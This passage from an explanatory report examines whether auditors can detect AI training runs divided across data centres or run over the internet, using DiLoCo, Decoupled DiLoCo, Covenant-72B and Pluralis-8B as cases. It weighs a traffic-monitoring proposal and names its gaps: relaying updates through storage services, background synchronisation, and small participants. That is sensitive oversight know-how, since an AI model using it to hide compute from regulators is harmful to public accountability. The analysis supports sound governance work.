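These arrangements need not be much of a problem for an auditor, because one company runs all the sites and knows how they were used together. WhiteFibre's bill for both data centres would presumably list them as a single cluster. But the auditor has to request records from the whole company, not just one building.

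Training over ordinary internet connections is harder to trace. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged all their results after every update. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by a factor of up to 500. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 updates, then sends the others only the overall change in its weights, and all the sites resume training from a combined version.

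Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo in which no site waits for the others. Each site sends pieces of its model in the background to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. The main purpose is reliability. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, training divided among 16 groups of chips did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for conventional training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Companies may therefore start dividing their runs even when all their chips are in one place.

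*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. In other experiments, models trained this way scored 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

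Lidin and colleagues say Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the internet so far, in both model size and compute. 0G Labs (2026), a rival company, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using 357 times less communication than the standard method. That model would be larger, but parameter counts alone don't show which run used more compute.

| Internet run | Participants | Training compute | Reported loss of efficiency |
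|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Chips computed 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion parameters | Up to 20 at once, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, the model in *Agora* | 330, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |

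These percentages measure different things, and the first two leave out the fact that copies of a model learn less from the same amount of computation when they train separately for a while. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a third, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one for the same result. *SPICE* (2026) reported some progress on this in November by having each site send fewer values to more partners. Such losses help the auditor a little, since a developer that needs 50% more computation for the same model is also billed for 50% more chip-hours.

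Internet runs are growing about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the largest conventional runs grow fivefold. At the end of 2025, internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips. But the legal thresholds don't rise as the largest runs grow. If growth continued at 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, internet runs would reach the European threshold around March 2027 and the American one about nine months later. Organisers could probably find enough chips to reach the European threshold, at least. Epoch AI notes that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

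### Is the exchange of data still visible?

Seferis and Fist argue that a leading run would still produce plenty of detectable traffic even if its communication were cut 1,000-fold. The figures from 2026 mostly support them. At 0.84 gigabits per second, a site would exchange about 800 terabytes in 90 days, roughly 12 times the size of the text needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Covenant-72B is a harder test because its participants sent only the largest changes in their weights and rounded them heavily, which made each message at least 146 times smaller. They also sent a message only once every 30 updates. Together, these measures cut the data each participant sent by a factor of nearly 4,400.

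Seferis and Fist suggest calculating their limit on data exchange by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. Covenant-72B had 72 billion parameters and, judging by its batch sizes, about 165,000 updates. At two bytes per parameter, the product is 24 petabytes, and a thousandth of that is 24 terabytes. A participant that stayed for the whole run would have sent about 11 terabytes and received about 180. Each participant's total traffic would therefore exceed the limit, but the traffic between any two of them would be around 22 terabytes, just below it. An auditor would need to set the limit lower or add up each participant's traffic with everyone else.

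The participants also exchanged their changes through a commercial storage service instead of sending them directly to one another. The run was open to anyone, and the organisers required this arrangement because it made the changes easier to check and faster to distribute. As a result, a cloud company hosting one participant would have recorded only traffic to and from a storage service that many ordinary customers also use. An auditor would also need the storage company's records to link the participants, and Seferis and Fist's proposal does not include records from storage companies.

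Two of their other arguments have become weaker. They expected data exchange at regular intervals to form a recognisable pattern. Covenant-72B fits this, with about 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computation, but Decoupled DiLoCo sends its data in the background while training continues, so its pattern would be much less distinct. They also wrote that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, which would make any exchange suspicious. That isn't a safe assumption now that companies openly train across several sites.

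The paper says that its method would fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost nothing, and that detection would be harder still if the parts could also be small. Nobody has shown that a large model can be trained with so little exchange. Small parts are already possible, since a participant in Covenant-72B needed only one server, which is far below the limit for rate or total computation. The whole run was about one-twentieth of the European threshold, so no law required anyone to detect it.

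Seferis and Fist expect that such advances may make records from the chips themselves necessary. Shavit's weight snapshots would suit divided runs well, because the operator would have to explain all the training that led to a snapshot, whichever chip or site it came from. The auditor would not have to notice the traffic between sites or match customer accounts. But the scheme works only if the chips take snapshots and an operator can explain them. In the Pluralis-8B run, machines left the network 607 times during the 40 days, and each contributor held only part of the model, so no contributor could have explained how the whole model was trained.
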